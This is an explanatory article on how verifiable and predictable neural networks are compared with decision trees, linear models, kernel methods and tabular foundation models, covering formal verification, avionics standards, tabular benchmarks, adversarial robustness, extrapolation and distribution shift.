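# How verifiable neural networks are compared with other machine learning methods

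## What does it mean to verify a learned model?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer fits a general formula to examples instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. The result, called a model, is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and gives an output, such as a label or a number. Many of the best-known models today are neural networks, but older kinds, such as linear models and decision trees, are still widely used. Verifying a model means proving that it meets a precise requirement on every input in a stated set. People often say that neural networks are harder to verify, predict and explain than the older kinds. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as verification and on what requirement there is to verify against.

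### Written rules and fitted numbers

A programmer might write an automatic brake with a rule that the car brakes whenever the closing speed is too high for the gap ahead. A reviewer can find that rule in the code, judge whether it is sensible, and check that the rest of the program follows it. For a learned brake, engineers instead collect past situations with the right answer to each, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a formula until its outputs match most of those answers. Those numbers determine when the car brakes. No line of code states the intended rule, so a reviewer can't tell from reading the code whether the brake does what the engineers intended.

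Conventional safety engineering relies heavily on that comparison. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues describe in *Formalise to automate* how Airbus develops cockpit software. Engineers turn system requirements into high-level requirements, then into an architecture and low-level requirements, then into source code and finally into executable code. They review each product against the one it came from. The low-level requirements cover every function in the program, down to single procedure calls. Nobody could write such a requirement for one weight in a neural network, because a single weight usually has no role of its own.

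*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) adds two more differences. Training is highly non-deterministic, whereas critical software needs a predictable, traceable development process. A trained model also has only probabilistic guarantees, which hold for data like the training data. The first point applies more to neural networks and random forests than to linear models, whose fitting usually gives the same result every time. The second applies to everything that learns from data. A decision tree's thresholds are fitted to data just as a network's weights are, even if a small tree is much easier to read.

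### The model families

A model family is a set of functions of the same form, and training picks one of them. A toy version of the brake shows how the forms differ. It is a classifier, a model that outputs one of a fixed set of labels. Its two inputs are the gap to the car ahead (x1) and the closing speed (x2), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model computes a score from them, and a positive score means "do not brake".

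A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds a constant. With two inputs, the score is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, and a straight line separates braking from not braking. A decision tree is a branching chart of yes-or-no questions, usually about one input each ("is the gap below 0.4?"), and each branch ends in a decision. Tree ensembles combine many trees. In a random forest, the trees are trained independently on random parts of the data and the majority vote decides. In gradient-boosted trees, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

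A support vector machine places the boundary where it leaves the widest margin between the two classes of training examples. That boundary can curve if the method uses a kernel function, which measures how similar two inputs are. Nearest-neighbour methods store the training examples and give a new input the most common label among those closest to it. A Gaussian process also predicts from similarity to the training examples, and it estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

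A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, z, of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network behaves exactly like a linear model within each region.

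Urban and Miné found that the vast majority of verification work concerned neural networks, and they knew of only one method for support vector machines. Single decision trees had received little attention because they were so much easier to verify that the problem did not seem interesting. Counting papers would therefore wrongly suggest that neural networks are easier to verify than single decision trees.

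### Testing, verification and explanation

Suppose the toy brake receives the input (0.6, 0.3), a moderate gap that is closing slowly, and each sensor reading may be off by up to 0.1. The true gap is then between 0.5 and 0.7, and the true closing speed is between 0.2 and 0.4. Does any input in that square change the model's answer?

Testing means running the model on chosen inputs and checking the results. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 puts 441 points in the square. If one of them gives a different answer, it is a counterexample and settles the question. If all 441 agree, the answer may still change somewhere between them. Testing every input is possible in principle, because a computer stores only finitely many numbers, but in the usual 32-bit format the square contains about 28 trillion distinct inputs. At a million runs per second, testing this one small square would take nearly eleven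 months. This model has only two inputs, while a small photograph has thousands.

Verification covers the whole square at once. A verifier uses the model's formula either to prove that the answer cannot change anywhere inside the square or to look for a point where it does.

Explanation, by contrast, concerns why the model gave the answer it did. An explanation of the brake's decision might be that the low closing speed contributed most to the score. That may help an engineer spot a model that relies on the wrong input, but it doesn't show what the model decides at (0.52, 0.39). Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, point out that the common methods for scoring each input's contribution rest on heuristics and that small changes to the input can distort the scores. They also describe a stricter kind of explanation, a set of input features that guarantees the decision even when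 the remaining features vary. Showing that a set does this requires a proof covering many inputs, so this kind of explanation overlaps with verification.

### What the verifier has to prove

The statement to be proved about a model is called a specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives its usual form as a pair of conditions, one on the inputs and one on the outputs. Programmers call these the precondition and the postcondition. The model meets the specification if every input that satisfies the precondition leads to an output that satisfies the postcondition. For the brake, the precondition is that x1 is between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the postcondition is that the answer matches the one at (0.6, 0.3).

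This particular specification is an instance of local robustness, the property that researchers study most. A model f is locally robust at an input x, within a distance e, if

for every x′ with max |x′_i − x_i| ≤ e, f(x′) = f(x).

Here f(x) is the label, so the score may change as long as its sign stays the same. The maximum is over the coordinates i, so every input may shift by up to e at the same time. The permitted region is a square with two inputs and a box with more. An input inside the region that receives a wrong label is an adversarial example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also define the maximal safe radius, the largest e for which the property holds at x.

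Local robustness is a weak property, since even a brake controller that never brakes has it at every input, for every e. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition is a little stricter because it requires f(x′) to equal the true label of x, which someone then has to know. Engineers would often prefer to prove a rule about the task itself, for instance that the car always brakes when the gap is below 0.1 and the closing speed is above 0.5. They can write that rule for the toy brake because both inputs are physical quantities. They mostly can't write one for a camera, because nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Local robustness avoids this problem by taking one image and requiring only that its near-copies receive the same label. The problem comes from the data, so a decision tree that took pixels as input would face it too.

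The other limitation is that the proof is local. It covers the square around (0.6, 0.3) but not the rest of the input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts local robustness with global robustness, which compares pairs of inputs drawn from anywhere in the input space. A classifier that brakes for some inputs and not for others must have a decision boundary, and two close inputs on either side of it get different labels. The definition of global robustness therefore uses two tolerances, one for how far apart the inputs may be and one for the outputs. Urban and Miné think global properties are better suited to safety-critical uses, and engineers would surely prefer them, but most existing proofs are local.

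### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier returns a proof of robustness, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result (*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, 2025). It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or a no. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound. The practical choice is usually between complete verifiers, which can be very slow, and sound but incomplete ones, which scale further because they replace the model's exact behaviour with a simpler overestimate of its possible outputs. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove robustness, the model may still be robust, because the overestimate may have been too loose.

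Complete verification is more attainable for learned models than for ordinary software. As Urban and Miné recall, Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct. Designers of software verifiers must therefore give up full automation, restrict the programs they handle, or accept that the tool will sometimes raise an alarm about a correct program. The theorem does not rule out complete, automatic verification of a trained tree or a feedforward ReLU network, because such a model performs a fixed, finite calculation. Complete verifiers exist for both, but their running time limits their use.

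### The standard that aircraft software sets

Verification is part of routine engineering in avionics, the electronics and software on board aircraft. Civil aircraft software has to comply with an international standard, DO-178C, whose supplement DO-333 covers formal methods, meaning verification by mathematical proof. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) identifies soundness as the supplement's key criterion. To meet it, an applicant must justify that the method never asserts a property that may be false. This excludes many commercial bug finders, which are useful for catching common mistakes but rely on simplifying assumptions, so code that passes without a warning may still fail.

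The best-known sound tool is Astrée, which analyses C programs without running them. It looks for run-time errors such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and out-of-bounds array access. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 it proved automatically that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, had no such errors. The analysis took an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. Miné and Delmas report that by 2015 Airbus was using Astrée on control programs of up to 650,000 lines at the most critical assurance level, though it did not yet claim certification credit for this.

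Urban and Miné write that Astrée can analyze programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. Results at that size are a little less clean than this suggests. Miné and Delmas ran an extension of the tool for concurrent programs on 2.1 million lines of cockpit software. After 24 hours, it had cleared 99.94% of the lines and left 1,095 alarms, each marking a place where it could not rule out an error. Airbus engineers got 8,573 and 10,735 alarms on two versions of a similar program. These results are impressive, but the proofs are incomplete as long as alarms remain unresolved.

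Astrée checks for errors, such as division by zero, that the definition of C already implies a program should avoid, so nobody has to write a new specification for each program. Brahmi and colleagues describe how engineers verify separately that the software flies the aircraft correctly. They write a formal contract for each C function and prove the functions one at a time, with a target of automating more than 95% of the proof steps. If Astrée were run on the C code of a learned braking system, it might show that the sums never overflow, but not that the car brakes in time. Local robustness is more like Astrée's guarantee than like a function contract, because it is also a general-purpose property that can be specified without saying what the system is for. A learned model can have something like a function contract only if someone can write down a rule about the task.

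Avionics engineers also insist that a proof apply to the program that runs. They can extend results about source code to the machine code by using a compiler that has itself been proved correct. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that its compiler had earned the first certification credit of this kind, for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. Astrée accounts for the rounding of numbers, whereas many neural network verifiers assume exact real arithmetic. Urban and Miné describe some exceptions, such as DeepPoly.

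*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows how this gap can matter, using the example of SoftSign, a common replacement for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that takes more computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign's output never falls as its input rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to roughly 0.93749994. A discrepancy that small is usually harmless, but it means that a proof about the exact function does not strictly apply to the one the computer runs. One remedy is to check the network's C code with the verifiers engineers already use for ordinary programs. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools returned the right verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and they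 could not reliably check more than a single layer at a time.

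## Do neural networks work on more kinds of data than other methods?

Engineers accept the difficulty of verifying neural networks largely because networks are supposed to work where other methods don't. Trees and kernel methods can represent any function that networks can, although some people believe otherwise. Networks do, however, learn well from more kinds of data. They learn well from images, sound and text, and more recently from tables, with exceptions.

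### What each model family can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko proved a version of what is now known as the universal approximation theorem. It concerned networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the inputs and the output, and later versions cover ReLU networks. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region K of the input space, and any tolerance ε > 0. Then there is a network g with one hidden layer such that

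|g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K.

With a single input, the reason is simple. If points along the graph of f are close enough together, the straight lines joining them stay within ε of f. A ReLU unit can produce a function that is flat up to some point and then rises or falls in a straight line, so a sum of such units, one for each segment, reproduces the joined lines exactly.

A decision tree can also use steps to approximate any continuous function f on a bounded region to within any tolerance ε. Its yes-or-no questions about single inputs can divide the region into boxes so small that f varies by less than ε inside each one, and each box gets a leaf that outputs the value of f at its centre. Kernel methods can approximate any such function this closely too if the kernel is suitable. One suitable choice is the common Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls off with distance along a bell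 curve and the model is a weighted sum of bumps. Linear models can't do this because their score is always a flat plane.

None of this limits how large the model has to be. Suppose the toy brake's score changes at most twice as fast as its inputs do, and the tree must stay within 0.05 of it. Boxes with sides of 0.05 are small enough, so this construction needs 400 leaves for two inputs and 20^10, or about ten trillion, for ten. Networks also become enormous for the hardest functions to approximate. Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) note in *TabPrep* that many of the models people use on tables are universal approximators in principle, and that the hard part is learning a function that generalises from limited data.

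Parity is a good example of the difference. The inputs are eight yes-or-no values, and the label is whether the number of yeses is odd. A tree with 256 leaves represents this function exactly. But trees are usually trained by picking one question at a time, whichever best separates the labels. No single question separates them here, because whatever the value of one input, half of the combinations of the others give an odd total.

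Networks can fail on parity as well. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI, tests ten pretrained networks on 2,000 such rows with 5% of the labels flipped. Three networks reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4%, but five stayed between 50.8% and 63.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. Neuralk-AI designed the test and made two of the three successful networks. Still, the wide spread within one model family shows that a theorem about what networks can represent is little help in predicting what they will learn.

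### Learning from images, sound and text

Suppose the brake has a camera instead of a range sensor. If a pedestrian moves ten pixels to the left, a person sees almost the same picture, but many pixel values change. A tree that tests whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.4 gains very little information. A kernel that compares two images pixel by pixel has the same problem.

To use these methods on images, engineers therefore first computed features, which summarise the raw data in a more useful form. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs detected pedestrians by dividing an image into small cells, tallying the directions of the edges in each cell, and passing the tallies to a linear support vector machine. Speech engineers measured the energy in different frequency bands, and people who classified documents counted words. These features worked well for their time, but somebody had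 to design them for each kind of data, and the model could not recover anything the designer had left out.

A neural network learns its features as it learns the task, and engineers can build what they know about the data into its architecture. For images, they usually use convolution. Each unit takes a small patch as input, say 3 by 3 pixels, and the network applies the same nine weights, called a filter, at every position. A filter that learns to detect vertical edges on the left of an image therefore also detects them on the right. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 grey image would need 50,176 weights, and without shared weights the network would have to learn to detect edges separately at each position. Later layers apply the same operation to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can detect larger and more complicated shapes.

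Text needs a different method, called attention, because the meaning of a word can depend on another word far away. For each word, the network computes a relevance score for every word in the passage, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information from all the words. In "the car stopped because it was too close", the network can give "car" a large weight when it computes the representation of "it". Networks built mainly from attention layers are called transformers.

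The same training method works for both designs. Gradient descent estimates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The chain rule gives these rates of change for any composition of differentiable functions. (ReLU is not differentiable at zero, but this causes little trouble in practice.) Engineers can therefore join image layers to text layers, add a few more layers on top, and train them all together.

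Ordinary decision trees don't fit into this scheme. A tiny shift in a tree's threshold usually changes none of its predictions, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to adjust the threshold. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) describes how the need for special training methods has kept trees out of systems that combine several kinds of data, and offers a way around it. His trees make hard yes-or-no decisions when they predict, but during training the gradient passes through each decision as if it were smooth. The obstacle therefore lies in the usual training method more than in trees themselves. But a tree trained this way on top of an image network would still rely on the network for its features.

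Learned features also carry over from one task to another. Engineers can pretrain a network once on millions of images or a very large body of text, then reuse most of it for a new task with few examples. Other methods can use these features too. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tables called BeyondArena, uses a pretrained language model to turn each free-text entry into 32 numbers, which are given to every method, including tree-based ones. It also tests a classical alternative, weighted word counts. The learned features usually did better on texts averaging up to 50 characters, while the word counts usually did better on longer ones, perhaps because 32 numbers can't hold much of a long text.

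A system that feeds a language model's features to trees still includes a neural network, so proving anything about how the system responds to raw text requires reasoning about the language model as well as the trees.

### Why trees used to win on tables

Tables lack the regularities that make convolution useful. The column next to "age" might be "postcode", and swapping the two doesn't change the problem. For years the best methods for tables were gradient-boosted trees, especially those built with the software packages XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

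The best-known study of this advantage is *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux, 2022). The researchers compared tree ensembles with several neural networks on 45 datasets of roughly 10,000 rows, trying hundreds of random settings for each model. The tree ensembles performed better, and the researchers ran further experiments to find out why.

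In one experiment, researchers smoothed the training labels by averaging them over nearby rows. This hurt the trees a good deal but barely affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had already been missing sharp jumps in the data. Adding uninformative columns hurt simple networks more than trees. When the researchers replaced the columns with random mixtures of all of them, the networks did better than the trees. A column such as income usually means something by itself, which helps a tree because it splits the data on one column at a time. Marton gives much the same explanation for the success of trees on tables.

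These experiments explain a real pattern, but the datasets were not ideal. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) later applied stricter criteria to existing benchmarks. They accepted 12 of the 47 datasets they counted in the 2022 study.

### What happened when benchmarks improved

TabArena is a public benchmark with a leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. They left out data derived from images because it was unclear whether methods for tables made sense there. They tested 16 models, most with a default setting and 200 random alternatives, and trained about 25 million model instances in total.

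The ranking depended on how they used those 201 settings. When they picked the best setting for each model, CatBoost came first. When they combined the predictions from several settings of each model, the top three were TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP. TabM and RealMLP are neural networks, so combining predictions evidently helped the networks more than it helped CatBoost. A combination of all the models did better than any single model, and they concluded that the contest between trees and networks was a false dichotomy. That may be right if only accuracy matters, but someone who has to verify the result is unlikely to want to combine every model.

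For *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 8,558 datasets, screened them with a language model and automatic filters, and kept 3,030. They ran eight models with default settings. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for all eight, they compared the best score from each of three groups. Boosted trees had the best score on 31.6% of these datasets, conventionally trained networks on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a pretrained network, on 34.5%.

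This near tie is less informative than it looks, because taking the best score in a group favours groups with more members, and TabPFN was alone in its group. By average rank, TabPFN came first and boosted trees second. The boosted trees also had only 100 trees each. The more useful finding is that conventional networks tended to win on larger tables, averaging about 8,300 rows, and TabPFN on smaller ones, averaging about 2,800. Trees did best where the columns had lopsided distributions. Jiang and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 50 datasets, the ranking could change a lot depending on which ones were chosen. TabArena has only 51, although its careful selection and repeated tests should reduce this problem.

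Even on tables, networks don't learn every feature they need. Suppose the right rule for the toy brake is to brake when the gap divided by the closing speed falls below some number. Plotted on the two original inputs, the boundary is a slanted line, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase. If an engineer adds the ratio as a third column, the tree can express the rule with a single question. Tschalzev and colleagues built a tool that adds such columns automatically, including ratios, products and differences. It improved results across TabArena for trees, networks, linear models and pretrained models. Without added columns, none of the models they examined could learn effects that depend on how a number compares with others in its group, such as a salary relative to the average for the same occupation. Hand-built features are still useful, and they can also make a small, checkable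 model good enough.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN belongs to a newer class of networks called tabular foundation models, which have changed how neural networks compare with other methods on tables since 2025. A conventional model is trained from scratch on each new table, whereas a tabular foundation model has already been trained on a huge number of other tables, usually artificial ones. To predict a label for a row in a new table, it takes that row and the table's labelled rows as input and outputs the label in one pass, without changing its weights.

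*Seldon TFM family* describes the usual way to generate the artificial tables. A program draws a random graph in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Starting from random noise, it computes each node's value by applying a random function to the values of the node's causes. It then uses some of the nodes as columns and another as the label. Repeating this can produce any number of tables with different structures, and the network trains by predicting hidden labels in them.

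There is a neat statistical reason why this works. Write D for the labelled rows, x* for the new row, y* for its unknown label, and φ for the recipe that produced the table. The ideal prediction averages over all the recipes that might have produced the data:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

Each recipe contributes its own prediction for the new row, weighted by how well it fits the labelled rows. Nobody can compute the integral that combines these predictions for a realistic range of recipes, but a network learns to approximate it by minimising its average prediction error (the negative log of the probability it gave to the right label) over many artificial tables. How well this works on a real table depends on how closely that table resembles the artificial ones.

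The version of TabPFN that Erickson and colleagues tested in 2025 accepted at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, and it was the best model on the 33 TabArena datasets within those limits. By autumn 2026, its successors led the whole leaderboard. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the October ratings for TabArena and BeyondArena. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, so a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a direct comparison.

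| Model | Type | TabArena, all tasks | BeyondArena, classification | BeyondArena, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | Foundation model | 1,957 | 1,405 | 1,498 |
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Conventional network | 1,476 | 1,206 | 1,274 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,143 | 1,170 |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,169 | 1,182 |
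| XGBoost, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 1,109 | 1,125 |

Regression means predicting a number instead of a label. Ratings can't be compared across columns because each benchmark has its own reference point and set of entries. In the TabArena column, Kumo-Tabular's lead over LightGBM implies that it would win about 96% of direct comparisons. On BeyondArena's classification tasks, its lead over CatBoost implies that it would win about 80% of them.

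Besides how often each method wins, TabArena measures how far its error is from that of the best method on each dataset. That gap averaged about 17% for LightGBM and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. Whether such a difference matters depends on the application. By 16 November, according to *Seldon TFM family*, the leaderboard had grown from 99 entries to 109, and a new version of a foundation model called LimiX-2 had overtaken Kumo-Tabular.

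A model trained only on artificial tables cannot have memorised the test data, which is a clear advantage in these comparisons. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, makes this point about forecasting company earnings, where a model that had seen the outcomes would look far better than it was. In his test, Google's TabFM was more accurate than several tree-based models, some of which produced predictions faster. He notes that this was only one task. Artificial training data also doesn't prevent developers from repeatedly adjusting a model until it does well on a public leaderboard.

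### Where foundation models fall behind

Most tests on TabArena split the data randomly into training and test rows, which assumes that future rows will resemble past ones. BeyondArena includes harder cases, such as tables with up to a million training rows, tables where the test data comes from a later period, and grouped tables, where the test rows come from hospitals, customers or other sources absent from the training data. It contains 142 datasets, selected from 1,128.

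*Beyond IID* reported its first results in June 2026. Foundation models clearly won on half of the datasets and at least drew on another 20%, while conventional methods were clearly better on the remaining 42. Many of those 42 were large, came from later periods or had hundreds of columns, so the researchers tried to separate the causes statistically. Only having more than 100,000 training rows and being grouped mattered significantly. Several of the researchers also develop TabPFN or a rival foundation model, TabICLv2, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate foundation models' weaknesses.

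Newer models have raised the average score since then, but large tables remain a practical problem. A foundation model has to process the labelled rows to predict, and a large table can exhaust its memory. When Neuralk-AI tested 15 models on 124 datasets, Kumo-Tabular and five others failed on the same two large tables. The typical time to predict 1,000 rows also varied among the ten best entries on TabArena in November, from under a tenth of a second to more than eight seconds, so some could be too slow for a system that must react quickly.

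Foundation models have a further drawback for anyone who wants a proof, because their predictions depend on every labelled row they read as well as on their weights, which number 213 million in the larger of Neuralk-AI's two public classifiers. A proof would hold only for one set of labelled rows, and adding a row would create a new function to verify. Retraining a tree ensemble changes it too, but the result is still a fixed list of thresholds and leaf values. Cheng and colleagues mention that mislabelled rows can also degrade a foundation model's predictions without any warning.

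### When engineers have a choice

When a system has a few meaningful inputs, engineers can usually choose between model families. The toy brake has two inputs, and either a small tree or a network could handle them. Foundation models may be more accurate on many tables, but boosted trees remain strong, and adding a well-chosen column may close part of the gap. Simpler families lose more accuracy. Tuned and combined linear models won only 29% of their comparisons on BeyondArena's classification tasks and 17% on its regression tasks. An engineer who needs a proof might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy, and with data like this can measure that loss before deciding.

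Engineers seldom have such a choice with camera images. They could go back to counting edges, but they would lose the learned features that made modern image recognition possible. A common compromise is to use a network to estimate the gap and closing speed from the image, and a decision tree or written rule to decide when to brake. The tree or rule is then easy to verify, but the proof assumes that the network's estimates are right.

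Simple methods work for some language tasks. For example, a linear model that counts words can filter spam tolerably well, and it is easy to analyse. But no tree or kernel method comes close to neural networks at following instructions or answering questions in ordinary language, so anyone who wants assurance about a system that does these things needs assurance about a neural network.

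## Does a more flexible model behave less predictably?

Both flexible and inflexible models can behave unpredictably. Engineers who choose a neural network for its accuracy often expect to lose some predictability, because a flexible family, one that can fit many different functions, has more ways to do something odd. But "predictable" can mean several things, and it helps to compare the families on each separately: whether a tiny change to an input flips the answer, what the model does with inputs unlike its training data, and whether retraining it gives the same behaviour. Networks have trouble with all three, as do trees and, in some cases, linear models, which are among the least flexible.

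### Small changes that flip the answer

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image network misclassify almost any picture by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Some later attacks changed far fewer pixels. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an example in which turning a single pixel green in a dashboard photograph changes a network's classification of a traffic light from red to green.

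Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy suggested in 2014 that these adversarial examples come from many small effects adding up. A linear model might have 784 pixels as inputs and weights that average 0.05 in size. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 784 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.78, which could easily change its sign. With the toy brake's two inputs and weights of the same size, the same shift would move the score by only 0.002. By this explanation, the number of inputs matters more than flexibility, and networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly over short distances.

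A tree ensemble's output stays flat as the input changes, then jumps. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) tested whether this protects tree ensembles against small changes to the input. They trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in small grey images. The boosted trees, the random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine all misclassified between 0.20% and 0.25% of the test images. For 100 images that every model classified correctly, they then looked for the smallest change that would flip each model's answer, measured by the number of altered pixels, the total change, the straight-line distance, and the largest change to any one pixel. On all four measures, the two tree ensembles took the smallest changes to flip.

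The researchers could compute the smallest change exactly for the trees, but for the network and the support vector machine they had to use a search that may have missed smaller changes, so those two models may look more robust than they are. However, they also solved the problem exactly for a model equivalent to a shallow network, built from sixty linear functions, and it did about as well as the deeper network. So the trees' last place probably isn't an artefact of the method. Still, this was only one task, and few people would use trees on images.

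Trees may do badly here because their thresholds can lie very close to the data. If a tree splits on whether a pixel is brighter than 0.4, lowering that pixel from 0.401 to 0.4 is enough to switch branches. In an ensemble of a thousand trees, small changes to several pixels can cross many thresholds at once.

Training can make a model harder to fool, within limits. Kantchelian and colleagues added altered images to the training data at every round of boosting, changing up to 28 pixels in each. The resulting trees withstood changes to more pixels than any other model in the test, with no loss of accuracy, but became easier to fool on the other three measures. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) accounted for the expected attack when choosing each tree's questions, and reported ensembles that were nearly insensitive to such attacks on three datasets. Engineers also train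 networks on attacked inputs. For both trees and networks, it is harder to prove that no adversarial example remains near a given input.

### Far from the training data

Suppose an engineer fits several models to eleven points on the curve y = x², evenly spaced from x = 0 to x = 1, and uses each model to predict y at x = 3. The correct answer is 9.

| Model | Prediction at x = 3 | Where it comes from |
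|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | The value at the closest training point |
| Decision tree | About 1 | The last leaf, which extends forever |
| Linear regression | 2.85 | The fitted line, y = x − 0.15 |
| ReLU network | About 4.8 | The slope of the network's last straight piece |
| Gaussian process | About 0 | The average assumed before seeing any data |

The network's prediction is based on a last piece that follows the curve between 0.9 and 1 and has no further bends. If that piece ran from 0.8 to 1, the prediction would be 4.6. Two networks that fit the data almost equally well can therefore give increasingly different predictions as x grows. The Gaussian process here uses the common Gaussian kernel, with similarity fading over a distance of about 0.3, and a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

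All of these predictions are wrong, but each follows a simple rule. The tree's behaviour is the easiest to foresee, although its output doesn't show that the input is outside the familiar range. The Gaussian process does show this, as its uncertainty rises from almost zero to the full prior standard deviation. Even so, the right answer is nine standard deviations from its prediction, because its uncertainty is only as reliable as the engineer's assumptions.

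Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this experiment in *TabularMath*. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into tables, with the problem's quantities as columns and the computed answer as the label. They trained each model on the 102 rows with the smallest answers and tested it on the 26 rows with the largest, counting a prediction as right if it matched the answer to the nearest whole number. None of the four tree ensembles got more than 0.2% right. The best network, a version of TabPFN, got 7.8% right, compared with 39.5% when the rows were split at random. Its predictions followed the trend reasonably well but usually missed the exact values.

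Ordinary linear regression scored 14.7%, and adding squares and products of the inputs raised its score to 38.0%. A program that searches for short formulas scored 76.1%. The test favours methods that look for formulas, because a formula generated every label and because those methods received only the problem's own quantities, without the derived columns given to the trees and networks. But the results still show how much performance depends on whether a model family's assumptions suit the task. More data didn't make up for unsuitable assumptions, as TabPFN's score rose by only 0.4 points with sixteen times as many rows.

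### Growing confidence

A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities, and people read the highest one as the model's confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for ReLU networks this number becomes misleading at a distance. Start from almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The network has finitely many linear regions, and a straight path cannot leave one and come back, because the regions are convex. The path must therefore end up in one region for good. From there on, each class k has a score of the form

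f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α, so the confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, gaps of 2, 4 and 8 correspond to confidences of about 88%, 98% and 99.97%. The only condition is that no two classes have the same v in that region, which is hardly ever a problem in practice.

A linear classifier is the case with one region, so it has the same defect. Hein and colleagues also proved that a model made of Gaussian bumps centred on the training points instead loses confidence far from the data, falling to an even split between the classes. Both that model and a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so flexibility can't explain the difference.

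Images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but networks were overconfident on images too. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures of those things, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 82.5% on random noise. Additional training on noise, with a penalty for confident answers, lowered confidence to 10% on noise, which is no better than guessing, and to 26% on house numbers, without raising the error on the original task. Confidence on photographs of other everyday objects barely changed, falling from 75.7% to 74.4%.

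This training can't remove the defect that the theorem describes, but changing the network's design can. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably built extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence, because the extra class outweighs the original ones far from the data.

### When the population changes

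Real inputs usually shift less far than x = 3, such as when a hospital starts admitting different patients or a bank starts lending in a new region. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks with shifts of this kind. In one task, the models learned to predict who votes in US presidential elections from data on people outside the South and were tested on Southerners.

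No method consistently beat boosted trees, even though Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which tuned baseline models lost accuracy on shifted data. Across all methods and tasks, higher accuracy on familiar data tended to go with higher accuracy on shifted data (a correlation of 0.81). The loss in accuracy varied widely by task. The best tuned boosted trees lost 1.25 percentage points when predicting income in new regions and 34.5 points when predicting students' answers in new schools. Training methods designed for shifts narrowed the gap between familiar and shifted data mainly by doing worse on familiar data.

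Tests of tabular foundation models have had similar results. These models are trained on artificial tables in which the labelled rows and the rows to predict always come from the same process. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness and proposes a monitor that raises an alarm when new data is likely to cause errors. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that TabPFN's second version coped reasonably well when only the mix of inputs changed, but badly when the relation between inputs and labels changed. It recommended trees as the general choice for changing conditions.

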